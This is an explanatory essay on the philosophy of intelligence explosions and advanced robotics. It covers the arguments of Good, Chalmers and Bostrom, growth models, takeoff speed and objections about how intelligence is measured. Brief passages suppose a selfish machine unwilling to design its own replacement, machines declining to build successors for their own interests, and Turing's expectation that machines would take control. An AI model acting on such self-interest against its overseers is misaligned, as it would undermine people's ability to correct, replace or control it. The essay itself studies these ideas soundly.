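# The philosophy of intelligence explosions and the ethics of advanced robotics

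## What an intelligence explosion is, and what counts as an advanced robot

An intelligence explosion is a supposed process in which machines design better machines, the new machines design better ones again, and machine intelligence climbs quickly to a level far above any human's. The statistician I. J. Good gave the process its name. "The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make," as Good put it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His reasoning runs like this:

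1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. That machine can beat the best human design, so it can design something better than itself.
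5. The second machine is a better designer than the first, so it can improve on the first machine's best design, which is itself. The same goes for every later machine.
6. If each machine does what it is capable of, machine intelligence keeps rising and people fall far behind.

Good left the fourth and fifth steps unstated. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled them out 45 years later, in *The Singularity* (2010).

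Someone could accept every step of the argument and still doubt that the machines would become much more intelligent. Suppose the second machine gains 10 points on some scale of intelligence, the third 5 and the fourth 2.5, with each later gain half the previous one. Each machine is more intelligent than its designer, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. The steps also set no time limit, so a century could pass between one machine and the next. To call the result an explosion, one must also assume that the gains stay large and come fast.

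Many quotations of Good's famous sentence drop its condition, that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vincent Müller includes the condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, but Chalmers ends the quotation just before it. Good still favored building the machine, and he opened the same paper by claiming that human survival depends on building it early.

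### Three meanings of "singularity"

Many writers call an intelligence explosion "the singularity", but they use that word for at least three different things.

Chalmers uses it for the process itself, the loop in which machines design better machines. He calls this the core sense of the term.

Others use "singularity" to mean a break in history. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used it this way in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, and compared the change he expected to the rise of human life on Earth. Chalmers cites an earlier, similar use by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Such a break would not strictly need Good's loop, because people might, by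 steady effort and without much help from earlier machines, build machines capable enough to change the course of history.

The word "singularity" also has a mathematical meaning. Some models of growth contain a vertical asymptote, a date that the curve approaches while rising past every finite level. This is called singular growth. No real quantity could follow such a curve to the end. Chalmers concedes that neither speed nor intelligence can increase without limit if energy is finite, or if relativity and quantum mechanics are roughly right. An asymptote is best read as a sign that the model must fail at some point before that date. It gives little indication of how far growth gets first, and Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

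The differences between these meanings matter because an objection to one may not apply to the others. For example, proving that intelligence cannot become infinite would not show that machines cannot far surpass people. The singularity hypothesis, the claim that philosophers mostly argue over, says that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until human history changes fundamentally. It combines the process with the historical break and does not require the asymptote.

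### The shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time stays fixed. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

Chalmers traces the standard example of that last idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, writing in 1985, and quotes a short version by Eliezer Yudkowsky from 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level AIs take over the designing. After two years their hardware runs twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computing speed in this model grows without limit as year 4 approaches.

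The table compares this curve, which has the value 4/(4 − *t*) after *t* years, with a linear and an exponential one. All three start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

| Year | Linear (adds 0.5 a year) | Exponential (doubles every 2 years) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
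| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 10 | 6 | 32 | no finite value |

Someone who measured only at the start and at year 2 could not tell whether growth was exponential or hyperbolic. Less than two years later, the hyperbolic quantity is more than four times the exponential one.

Chalmers calls this example a "speed explosion" because, in his usage, a machine that thinks the same thoughts twice as fast is not more intelligent. In principle, a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, though they would reinforce each other if they happened together.

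The table leaves out a middle case, in which growth is super-exponential, with a percentage growth rate that keeps rising, but never reaches an asymptote. For example, if the first doubling takes 2 years and each later one takes 2 years divided by its number in the sequence (1 year, then ⅔, then ½, and so on), the quantity grows a millionfold in a little over seven years. That would presumably feel explosive to anyone living through it. But the sum of the doubling times has no upper limit, so the quantity stays finite on every date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected this class of growth, and that singular growth is harder to achieve than recent models borrowed from economics suggest.

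### Recursive self-improvement

The supposed cause of an intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. One form is a single program rewriting its own code, but Good mostly had in mind machines that design their successors. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

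Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, in *Rebooting the Singularity*, define the singularity hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can *contribute* to AI research. This requires much less ability than Good's ultraintelligent machine would have. On this definition, the feedback loop can begin while people still choose the research questions, judge the results and do most of the work.

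How much the loop matters at that stage depends on what people still have to do. A project might have ten months of work, done one task after another. If AI takes over one month's worth and finishes it instantly, the project still lasts nine months, and making the AI faster at that task won't shorten it further. If AI takes over nine months' worth, the project lasts one month. Human involvement can therefore keep the loop weak for a long time without breaking it, and the loop can strengthen abruptly as AI takes over the last human tasks. Forethought gives a pivotal role to the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. A laboratory that needs a year to turn an idea into a new system will see a slower explosion than one that needs a week, even if the gain per trip is the same.

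### What counts as an advanced robot

Everything so far could happen inside computers, but robots act on the physical world. Müller distinguishes AI, which is software, from robots, which are physical machines. A robot uses sensors to register its surroundings, computation to decide what to do, and actuators, such as a gripper or a turning wheel, to exert force on them.

This definition includes machines that people don't usually think of as robots, such as driverless cars and autonomous aircraft. Müller notes that only a very small portion of current robots have a human shape. A chatbot is not a robot, because it has no actuators of its own. A thermostat that switches a boiler on and off is very nearly one, which suggests that being a robot is a matter of degree.

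The typical industrial arm ranks low on that scale. It follows a completely defined script, with minimal sensory input and no learning or reasoning, so the factory has to be kept as predictable as possible. If a part is five centimetres out of place, the gripper closes on air. A general-purpose AI model, trained on a wide range of material rather than for a single job, can replace the script. It takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words, and produces the movements. If a part is out of place, new images show where it is and the model adjusts the movement. At least in principle, the same machine can take on another task without an engineer writing another script.

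On this view, a robot is more advanced the more it can decide for itself on the spot, and the more tasks it can do this for. Appearance matters little, so a humanoid that waves at visitors on a timer is less advanced than a plain delivery cart that finds its own way through a crowd. Müller similarly treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Engineers call a system autonomous to the extent that it operates without human control, which is much less than the self-government that philosophers link to moral responsibility.

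Robots had not reached the far end of this scale by early 2026, when Müller, a philosopher, surveyed the field in the current revision of his entry. Typical industrial robots still followed scripts, though engineers were using more AI in robots of all kinds, including humanoids, chiefly for perception and the control of movement. Care robots, such as machines that help to lift patients or a robotic arm that helps someone to eat, were still concept studies in real settings. Experts disagreed about whether fully autonomous cars already existed or were still a long way off. Autonomous weapons existed, at least for targets that are easy to identify, such as ships, aircraft and buildings. Müller thinks machines are gaining physical skills more slowly than intellectual ones, much as robots that play football are taking longer to develop than computers that play chess.

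### How the two debates met

Writers discussed intelligence explosions and robots together almost from the start. In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control, in a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Good's 1962 essay described how this might happen. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was made, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop "explosively", meaning far faster than any science ever had. The same machines would design low-grade robots, whose "brains" would probably stay in the main machines and signal continually to their "bodies". These robots would be efficient enough to cause unemployment. Good guessed 1978 as the date. *Miscellaneous nonfiction,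 and a bibliography*, Vinge's own list of his essays, dates his first use of the Singularity in print to January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*. Ten years later he predicted in an essay that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. The roboticist Hans Moravec, one of the few academics whom Chalmers credits with early work on the subject, hosted a copy of that essay on his university web pages. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy brought the worry to general readers in a magazine essay that presented robotics, along with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, as a danger to humanity.

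In 2010 Chalmers complained that academic philosophers had mostly ignored the idea of an intelligence explosion, leaving it to internet forums, popular books and workshops, and he set out to give it a proper argument. The same year, he and Uziel Awret agreed to build a symposium around his lecture. It drew more than twenty commentaries and filled two issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. As Awret recounts in his *Introduction* (2012), Francis Heylighen argued in the symposium that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings and that an AI confined to a virtual world would lose much of its capacity. Robot ethics had meanwhile developed as a separate field, with its first publications in the early 2000s. Müller's encyclopedia entry, first published in 2020, brought the two literatures together. It covers systems that are only AI, only robots, or both, so it discusses care robots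 and autonomous weapons as well as superintelligence. Müller does not treat the singularity as established, but he holds that even philosophers who reject the arguments for it should admit that they might be wrong, and that this is enough to justify the discussion.

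## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good took the first ultraintelligent machine for granted, and he never said how large each later improvement would be. Chalmers tried to fill both gaps. He sorts machines into three grades. "AI", in his usage, is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

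1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the next machine. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be close to trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence.

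"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Many believers in the singularity expected much faster progress. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that this conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually take people just as far. Chalmers answered in his 2012 reply to the symposium that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade. At that rate they would gain 90 points in 300 years, which might bring people to AI+ but nowhere near AI++. He thought cultural and economic growth was more powerful, but saw little reason to expect it to produce a gain as large as the gap between a mouse and a human within centuries.

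Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behavior. This lets him set aside the argument, made by the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still lack a mind. A machine that produced superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

### Reaching human level

Chalmers's main reason for expecting human-level AI is brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior. He argues that the brain is a machine, a system of parts that interact according to laws, and that people will be able to emulate it before long. If intelligence is measured by behavior, an emulation that behaves like a person is as intelligent as a person, so he concludes that there will be AI.

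Some critics of AI deny that the brain works like a computer program. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks it exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that it works by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies that his argument does not require an AI to be an ordinary computer. If brains exploit unusual physics, engineers could presumably exploit it too. This reply would fail if something nonphysical steered the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for that, but he does not consider the matter settled.

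The timing is harder to defend. In 2012 Chalmers estimated that it would take until the end of this century to simulate individual brain cells and their connections well, another century to simulate whatever other structure matters, and a third century to simulate the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were rough guesses, but they show how much the premise relies on "before long" meaning centuries.

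Chalmers's second argument was from evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that our own existence tells us little about how easily intelligence evolves. Even if it evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets, anyone able to ask the question would be living on one of them. Intelligence in octopuses, which evolved separately, is better evidence, because we would exist even if octopuses had not become intelligent. Chalmers accepted enough of this objection to use the evolutionary argument only as secondary support.

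### From human level to above it

Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ relies on the idea of an extendible method. A method of building intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces the first AI, an improved version of it should soon produce an AI+.

Some methods of creating human-level intelligence fail this test because improving the method does not produce greater intelligence. Reproduction, the usual method, fails because parents who get better at conceiving do not have more intelligent children. Brain emulation also fails beyond a certain point, because a more accurate emulation of an average brain still produces an average mind.

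This is a problem for the whole argument because emulation is also Chalmers's main reason for expecting human-level AI. He therefore needs another way to get from emulation to AI+, and he suggests several. Emulated researchers, running on faster hardware or in large groups, could look for a better method. Engineers could modify an emulated brain instead of just copying it. Or emulations could teach scientists enough about thinking to let them build something new. All of these seem possible, but they make AI+ depend on further research, which is less certain to succeed than improving a method that already works.

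The other routes to AI that Chalmers considers don't need an intermediate step. Programmers can improve almost any program. If AI came from machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from data or experience, researchers could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. They could do the same with artificial evolution, which breeds programs by variation and selection. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so if one of them reached human level, it would have been built by the kind of method that Chalmers's argument requires.

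The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that at this stage a small extension is enough. He does not expect one method to lead all the way to AI++, because more intelligent machines should keep finding new methods. An opponent could still claim that human intelligence happens to be the highest possible, or that humans can create intelligence only up to exactly their own level. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible, but he cannot rule either out.

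### From AI+ to AI++

The last step makes Good's argument precise. The difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its designer sets a minimum increment. If each machine builds a successor that is more intelligent by at least that increment, enough generations will lead to AI++.

McDermott objected that the gains might shrink to nothing, and Chalmers replied that his definitions already exclude this by fixing a minimum step. But the definitions don't show that any machine could keep making steps of that size. For that, Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

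Suppose that the first AI+ is 10% more capable than its designer and that the thesis holds. This machine is its designer's best design. Because it is a 10% better designer, it can design a machine 10% more capable than itself, and each later machine can do the same. Capability takes 25 generations to grow tenfold and 49 to grow a hundredfold.

If each gain is instead half the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. The table shows these two cases and two milder departures from strict proportionality, with capability given as a multiple of the starting level.

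| Size of each gain (the first is 10%) | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 25 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth larger than the last | 1.78 | 4.36 | about 2,700 | none |
| Same as the last | 1.61 | 2.59 | 10.8 | none |
| A tenth smaller than the last | 1.48 | 1.88 | 2.47 | 2.65 |
| Half the last | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The result depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink. If each gain is a tenth smaller than the one before, the machine never becomes three times as capable as it was at the start. To become ten times as capable, it needs each gain to be about 96% as large as the one before. We may not be able to tell from the first few generations which row applies, because the second and third rows differ by less than 10% after five generations.

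Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of machine that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. He suggests that 100 generations might be enough, depending on the size of the step. He also concedes that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence. A tenfold gain on one scale is a gain of a single point on a logarithmic version of it, so the argument is only interesting for a measure that roughly matches what people ordinarily mean by "intelligent".

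Chalmers supports the thesis by arguing that a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%, as in the top row of the table. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He says Turing was only slightly better at designing things, at least on a scale that runs far beyond humans, yet what they designed differed enormously, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

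One example from the earliest days of a field is thin support for such an important assumption. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that it cannot show that high rates of growth would continue. Chalmers himself claimed only "some plausibility" for the thesis. In his 2012 reply, he wrote that the success of the whole argument may depend largely on it, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 contributions to the symposium had focused on it.

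The same reply includes a good test of the argument, which came from a teacher in the audience at one of his talks. A "superteacher" would surpass every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. Almost nobody expects one, yet the reasoning has the same form as Good's, so the form can't be what makes Good's argument convincing. Chalmers suggests that proportionality fails for teaching. A teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and there is a limit to how much the human brain can absorb. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to explain why designing machines is different. One possible answer is that a designer can change the machine's "brain", while a teacher has to work with the one the pupil already has.

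If returns do diminish, Chalmers falls back on speed, since a machine only somewhat more intelligent than people could also be very much faster. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He thinks such a being would be as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, if not a mouse. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a team of the same size would have to work about 158 million times faster. It would also have to do without most physical experiments and construction, which don't speed up just because their planners think faster.

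### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of problem for his argument. An obstacle in the nature of intelligence would make one of his premises false. With a defeater, the premises would still be true, but people or machines would not use the abilities the premises describe.

An intelligence explosion may be limited by the nature of intelligence itself, if there is a limit to how intelligent a mind can be. Chalmers doubts that humans are near any such limit, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to one. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued in the symposium that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers answered that large gains in intelligence are still possible within a class, since mice, apes and Einstein might all belong to the same one.

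A subtler possibility is that human-like minds sit on a local peak, where every small change makes them worse even though higher peaks exist elsewhere. Chalmers replies that minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are many paths upward, and that designers can leap to a promising kind of design some distance away instead of moving in small steps. He regards diminishing returns as the most serious difficulty of this kind, and answers it with the Turing example and the fallback to speed.

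An intelligence explosion might also be limited to abilities other than the ones we care about. A machine could get better and better at programming without getting better at science or at making peace. Chalmers calls it an open question whether these other abilities would improve too, but he suspects that good designers would at least be able to design systems that have them.

Disasters and resource shortages could prevent an intelligence explosion. Chalmers can't exclude a world war or a technological accident that ends technical progress before anyone builds an AI+. Most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of energy or another resource. But he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and he thinks the machines would probably find new ways to exploit energy.

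He considers lack of motivation the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. People might decide against building AI+, or governments might ban it. The machines might also decline to build successors, either because people designed them that way or because they saw that a successor would not serve their interests.

Chalmers doubts that active prevention could succeed forever. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would probably not stop the research, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. He also suggests that even if some machines were reluctant to create better AI, a single AI+ that greatly valued doing so might be enough to start the process. He acknowledges that if other AI+ systems already exist when this machine appears, they might keep it under control.

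Chalmers concludes that defeaters are not obvious enough to justify dismissing the hypothesis, so people should take it very seriously. These replies don't prove that defeaters won't arise, and he doesn't claim that they do. By his count, about four of the 26 symposium pieces wholeheartedly endorsed a singularity and about seven firmly rejected it. Only three of those seven engaged with his argument in detail.

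### Bostrom's formula

Chalmers says little about how quickly machines would pass through the later stages, beyond "within decades". Bostrom, who is also a philosopher, made speed his main subject in a chapter of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). He calls the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff". A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He concedes that history contains no change of this size at moderate or fast speed. He still thinks a slow takeoff improbable, and he gives his reasons in terms of a formula:

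Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort, so an hour from a brilliant engineer counts for more than an hour from a poor one. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If 100 researchers raise a system's score by 10 points in one year, and it takes 200 equally good researchers to add another 10 the next year, recalcitrance has doubled.

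Bostrom calls the formula only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms. But it separates two questions that the proportionality thesis treats as one: how much better a smarter machine is at design, and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Forethought describes equations like this one, which relate the speed of improvement to current capability, as a common way to model recursive self-improvement.

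### Why recalcitrance might be low

People usually make the easiest improvements first, so recalcitrance tends to rise. Bostrom thinks it could nevertheless fall around human level. He compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, which is easy at first with the corners and edges, harder in the middle, and easy again when few pieces are left.

Part of his case concerns algorithms. Human-level AI might depend on a single missing insight, and finding it could make a system jump from below human level to far above it. Or a system might combine specialized tricks with a general reasoner. While the general reasoner gives worse answers than the tricks, improving it has no visible effect. Once its answers become better, the whole system suddenly starts to improve as fast as the general reasoner does, with no extra effort from its designers.

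Judging machines by human standards may also make their progress hard to see. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that people put the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, though the two would be almost at the same point on a scale of all possible minds. A machine that improved at a steady pace would seem stupid for a long time, then pass the whole human range in about a month.

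A machine's knowledge might be easier to improve than its algorithms. Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at the speed of TextRunner, a research system that processed 500 million web pages. Within weeks, it could master everything in the Library of Congress. He calls such a store of existing material a "content overhang". There might also be a "hardware overhang" if enough computers already exist to run vast numbers of copies of the first human-level program. A system that ran on one personal computer could grow by a factor of thousands for a million dollars.

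Both overhangs depend on conditions that AI development has not met well. Bostrom's library example works only if the machine reaches human level before it has absorbed what people have written, but developers now train models on huge amounts of text from the start. He also warns that expanding the hardware would be expensive if the first human-level system already needed a supercomputer, and today's leading models need large data centers. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, similarly argues that the overhangs are one-off events and that developers have probably used them up already.

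### Why design effort might grow

Bostrom's case doesn't depend on low recalcitrance, because takeoff could still be fast if recalcitrance stayed the same or even rose somewhat, as long as design effort grew quickly enough.

Bostrom divides the effort that goes into improving a system into the system's own contribution, the contribution of the project that built it, and the contribution of the rest of the world. At first, nearly all of it comes from people. As the system approaches human level and begins to look valuable, more investors and researchers join, so the total rises even if the machine does little. Later the machine may contribute more than everyone else combined, a point Bostrom calls the "crossover". After that, any gain in the machine's capability brings a proportional gain in the effort that goes into improving it further.

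If recalcitrance is constant and the machine does all the work of improving itself, its intelligence *I* grows at a rate proportional to *I*, so the growth is exponential. Bostrom thinks the doubling time could be extremely short, even seconds in some scenarios, if the improvements are to software and need no new factories.

### A model that diverges in 18 months

His best-known illustration assumes that recalcitrance falls. Before the crossover, people apply a constant amount of effort, *c*, and the system's intelligence doubles every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as much intelligence as the last, yet takes the same effort. So every unit of intelligence must be getting easier to add, and the simplest way to write this is to set recalcitrance at 1/*I*. Dividing effort by recalcitrance gives

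d*I*/d*t* = *c* ÷ (1/*I*) = *cI*,

which is the steady exponential growth that the model started from.

Bostrom then lets the machine join in. He measures intelligence in such units that a machine of intelligence *I* supplies *I* units of design effort, and he keeps recalcitrance at 1/*I*. The equation becomes

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*.

At the crossover, *I* equals *c*, so the total effort is twice what people supply alone. After another *t* months, the machine's intelligence is *u*/(2 − *u*) times its crossover level, where *u* is 2 raised to the power *t*/18. It first doubles after about 7.5 months, and the next three doublings take roughly 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. At 18 months *u* equals 2, so the denominator is zero and the curve has no finite value. Bostrom says the machine reaches a thousand times its crossover level at 17.9 months, though the equation gives about 17.97.

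The machine therefore reaches the asymptote in exactly the time that people alone would take to double its intelligence. This happens because a more intelligent machine does more design work, and each unit of that work achieves more as recalcitrance falls. Without that fall, the model gives exponential growth at most. If recalcitrance instead rose in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty would cancel the machine's extra effort, and its own work would produce only linear growth.

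Bostrom offers the model as an illustration. He claims only that the feedback after the crossover strongly tends to make takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. He admits that nobody yet knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve near human level and that a slow takeoff remains possible.

Bostrom bases the assumption of falling recalcitrance on the steady improvement of computers, which he attributes to roughly constant effort. Thorstad argues that this misreads the history. Chalmers's argument does not require recalcitrance to fall. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last and takes the same time to build, capability grows exponentially. In Bostrom's terms, this requires only that recalcitrance stay constant while the machines do the work.

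## The objection that the idea is incoherent

The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom treat intelligence as a number, so that a machine can be 10% more capable than its designer, or *I* can double in 7.5 months. Some critics object that no such number exists. Others claim that a system can't design anything more intelligent than itself. If either group is right, there is no point in asking how fast the machines would improve.

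### Whether intelligence is one thing

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists explain this by a single underlying ability, which they call general intelligence, or *g*. But the statistician Cosma Shalizi, whom Chalmers cites, argues that *g* is a statistical artifact. Even if *g* is real in people, a machine's abilities may not go together as ours do. A pocket calculator, for example, is better at arithmetic than any person but can do nothing else.

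Ranking systems with different strengths requires deciding how much each ability counts. Suppose one machine scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in writing, and another scores 70 and 80. The second ranks higher if the two subjects count equally, but the first ranks higher if mathematics counts three times as much.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University points to a deeper disagreement over what intelligence is. AI researchers mostly test what a system can do, but one of them, François Chollet, argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns to do new things. On his view, a machine that passed every test after training on most of the internet could still be less intelligent than a child. In the 2012 symposium, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn argued, according to Awret's summary, that information depends on its context, which makes it harder to improve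 the definition of intelligence.

Chalmers's answer is to restate the argument without the word "intelligence". He uses two capacities, *G* and *H*:

1. *G* amplifies itself. A system with more *G* is at least proportionately better at creating systems with *G*.
2. People can create a system with more *G* than they have.
3. *H* is a capacity that people care about, and a large enough increase in *G* always produces at least a certain small increase in *H*.
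4. So, absent defeaters, *G* will explode, and *H* will explode with it.

*G* might be programming ability, and *H* some particular kind of reasoning. This version makes sense even if there is no such thing as general intelligence, because one can compare two programmers without a theory of the mind. But the argument now relies on its third step, rather than the word "intelligence", to connect *G* to *H*, and that step is weaker than it looks. Suppose *G* grows by 10% a generation and each further step in *H* takes a tenfold increase in *G*. *H* then gains one step roughly every 25 generations, rising without limit but at a steady pace that few people would call an explosion.

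We also cannot assume that *H* will keep rising at all. Chalmers treats this as a separate question for each capacity. He finds the link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and he warns that abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in artificial systems.

Ord gives a reason to think that some abilities of today's AI might improve without others. Much recent progress has relied on training in which the system attempts a task, an automatic check marks the answer, and whatever led to correct answers is reinforced. This suits programming, because code can be tested by running it. No comparable check exists for whether political advice is wise. Ord argues that on tasks without such a check, current systems might stop improving even with unlimited computing power. An explosion in programming ability could then leave political judgment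 roughly unchanged.

Chalmers has two replies to this sort of worry. The first is that the link between *G* and *H* has to hold for only one type of system that people can build. The second is that good designers might build systems with abilities they lack themselves, so a foolish programmer would be enough if it could build a wise machine. But the second reply brings the problem back, because the programmer would need some way to tell whether the machine was wise.

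So the argument survives the charge of incoherence, but its defenders have to show the link for each ability separately. Their case is good where a machine can check its own answers quickly and weaker where nobody can. Science falls in between, since experiments check answers, but often slowly. The argument that superintelligence would be dangerous also depends on which abilities "intelligence" includes.

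### Whether "twice as intelligent" means anything

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems from least to most intelligent, we still wouldn't know what numbers to give them. Ord thinks far fewer people have noticed this problem. He gives the example of chess programs, which researchers usually rate on the Elo scale. Elo ratings derive from a more basic quantity, playing strength. If one player has three times the strength of another, the stronger player's odds of winning are three to one. An Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, adjusted by arbitrary constants so that the numbers resemble those of an older rating system.

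Under the usual Elo formula, a gain of 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.78, and a gain of 400 points multiplies them by 10. The table, which ignores draws, shows a program that gains 100 points every year and keeps playing an opponent who never improves.

| Year | Program's Elo rating | Odds of beating the opponent | Chance of beating the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
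| 1 | 2,100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Over the same games, the rating rises linearly, the odds of winning rise exponentially, and the chance of winning levels off just below 100%. Ord complains that some papers present chess programs as improving only linearly, when "exponentially" would be an equally good description.

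"Twice as good at chess" is just as unclear. It could mean twice the playing strength, which is a lead of only 120 Elo points, or twice the rating, say 2,800 against 1,400, which is more than 3,000 times the strength. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no predictions, but those two ratings would become 3,800 and 2,400, and one would no longer be twice the other.

The order of the players stays the same on all these scales. Chalmers's definition of AI+ needs only this order, because it requires a machine to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His definition of AI++, or superintelligence, also depends on distances, because the machine must be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Suppose a mouse scores 1, the most intelligent person 100 and a machine 1,000. The machine is 900 points above the person, who is 99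 points above the mouse, so the machine counts as superintelligent. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the same three scores become 0, 2 and 3. The machine no longer qualifies, because it is only half as far above the person as the person is above the mouse.

Chalmers requires a measure that roughly matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in the symposium that any measure people devise will be so human-centered that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on that measure would still matter enormously. This is a fair answer to Dennett, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a scale and its logarithm, since both could capture the same thing.

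Whether progress is super-exponential can also depend entirely on how we measure it. Suppose a quantity doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, three times in the third and four times in the fourth. Starting from 1, it grows to 2, 8, 64 and 1,024. Its percentage growth rate rises every year, so its growth is super-exponential. If we instead count doublings, which is a logarithmic measure, the values are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10. The growth rate then falls from 200% in the second year to 67% in the fourth, so growth on this measure is not super-exponential.

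Singular growth is less sensitive to this choice. The hyperbolic curve described earlier, which reaches 2, 4, 8 and 16 at years 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, passes every finite level before year 4. Its logarithm reaches only 1, 2, 3 and 4 on those dates, but infinitely many more doublings follow before year 4, so the logarithm passes every finite level too. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. Similar measures always agree on whether growth is singular. (Whether a real feedback loop could grow like this is a separate matter, which depends on its generation time.)

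Not all measures are similar, however. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures, which is how long a system runs, on average, before it makes a mistake. A system that gets 99% of tasks right fails about once in 100 tasks. At 99.9% it fails once in 1,000, and at 99.99% once in 10,000. If its accuracy keeps improving and reaches 100% on some date, the time between failures goes to infinity as that date approaches, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes at a certain kind of task.

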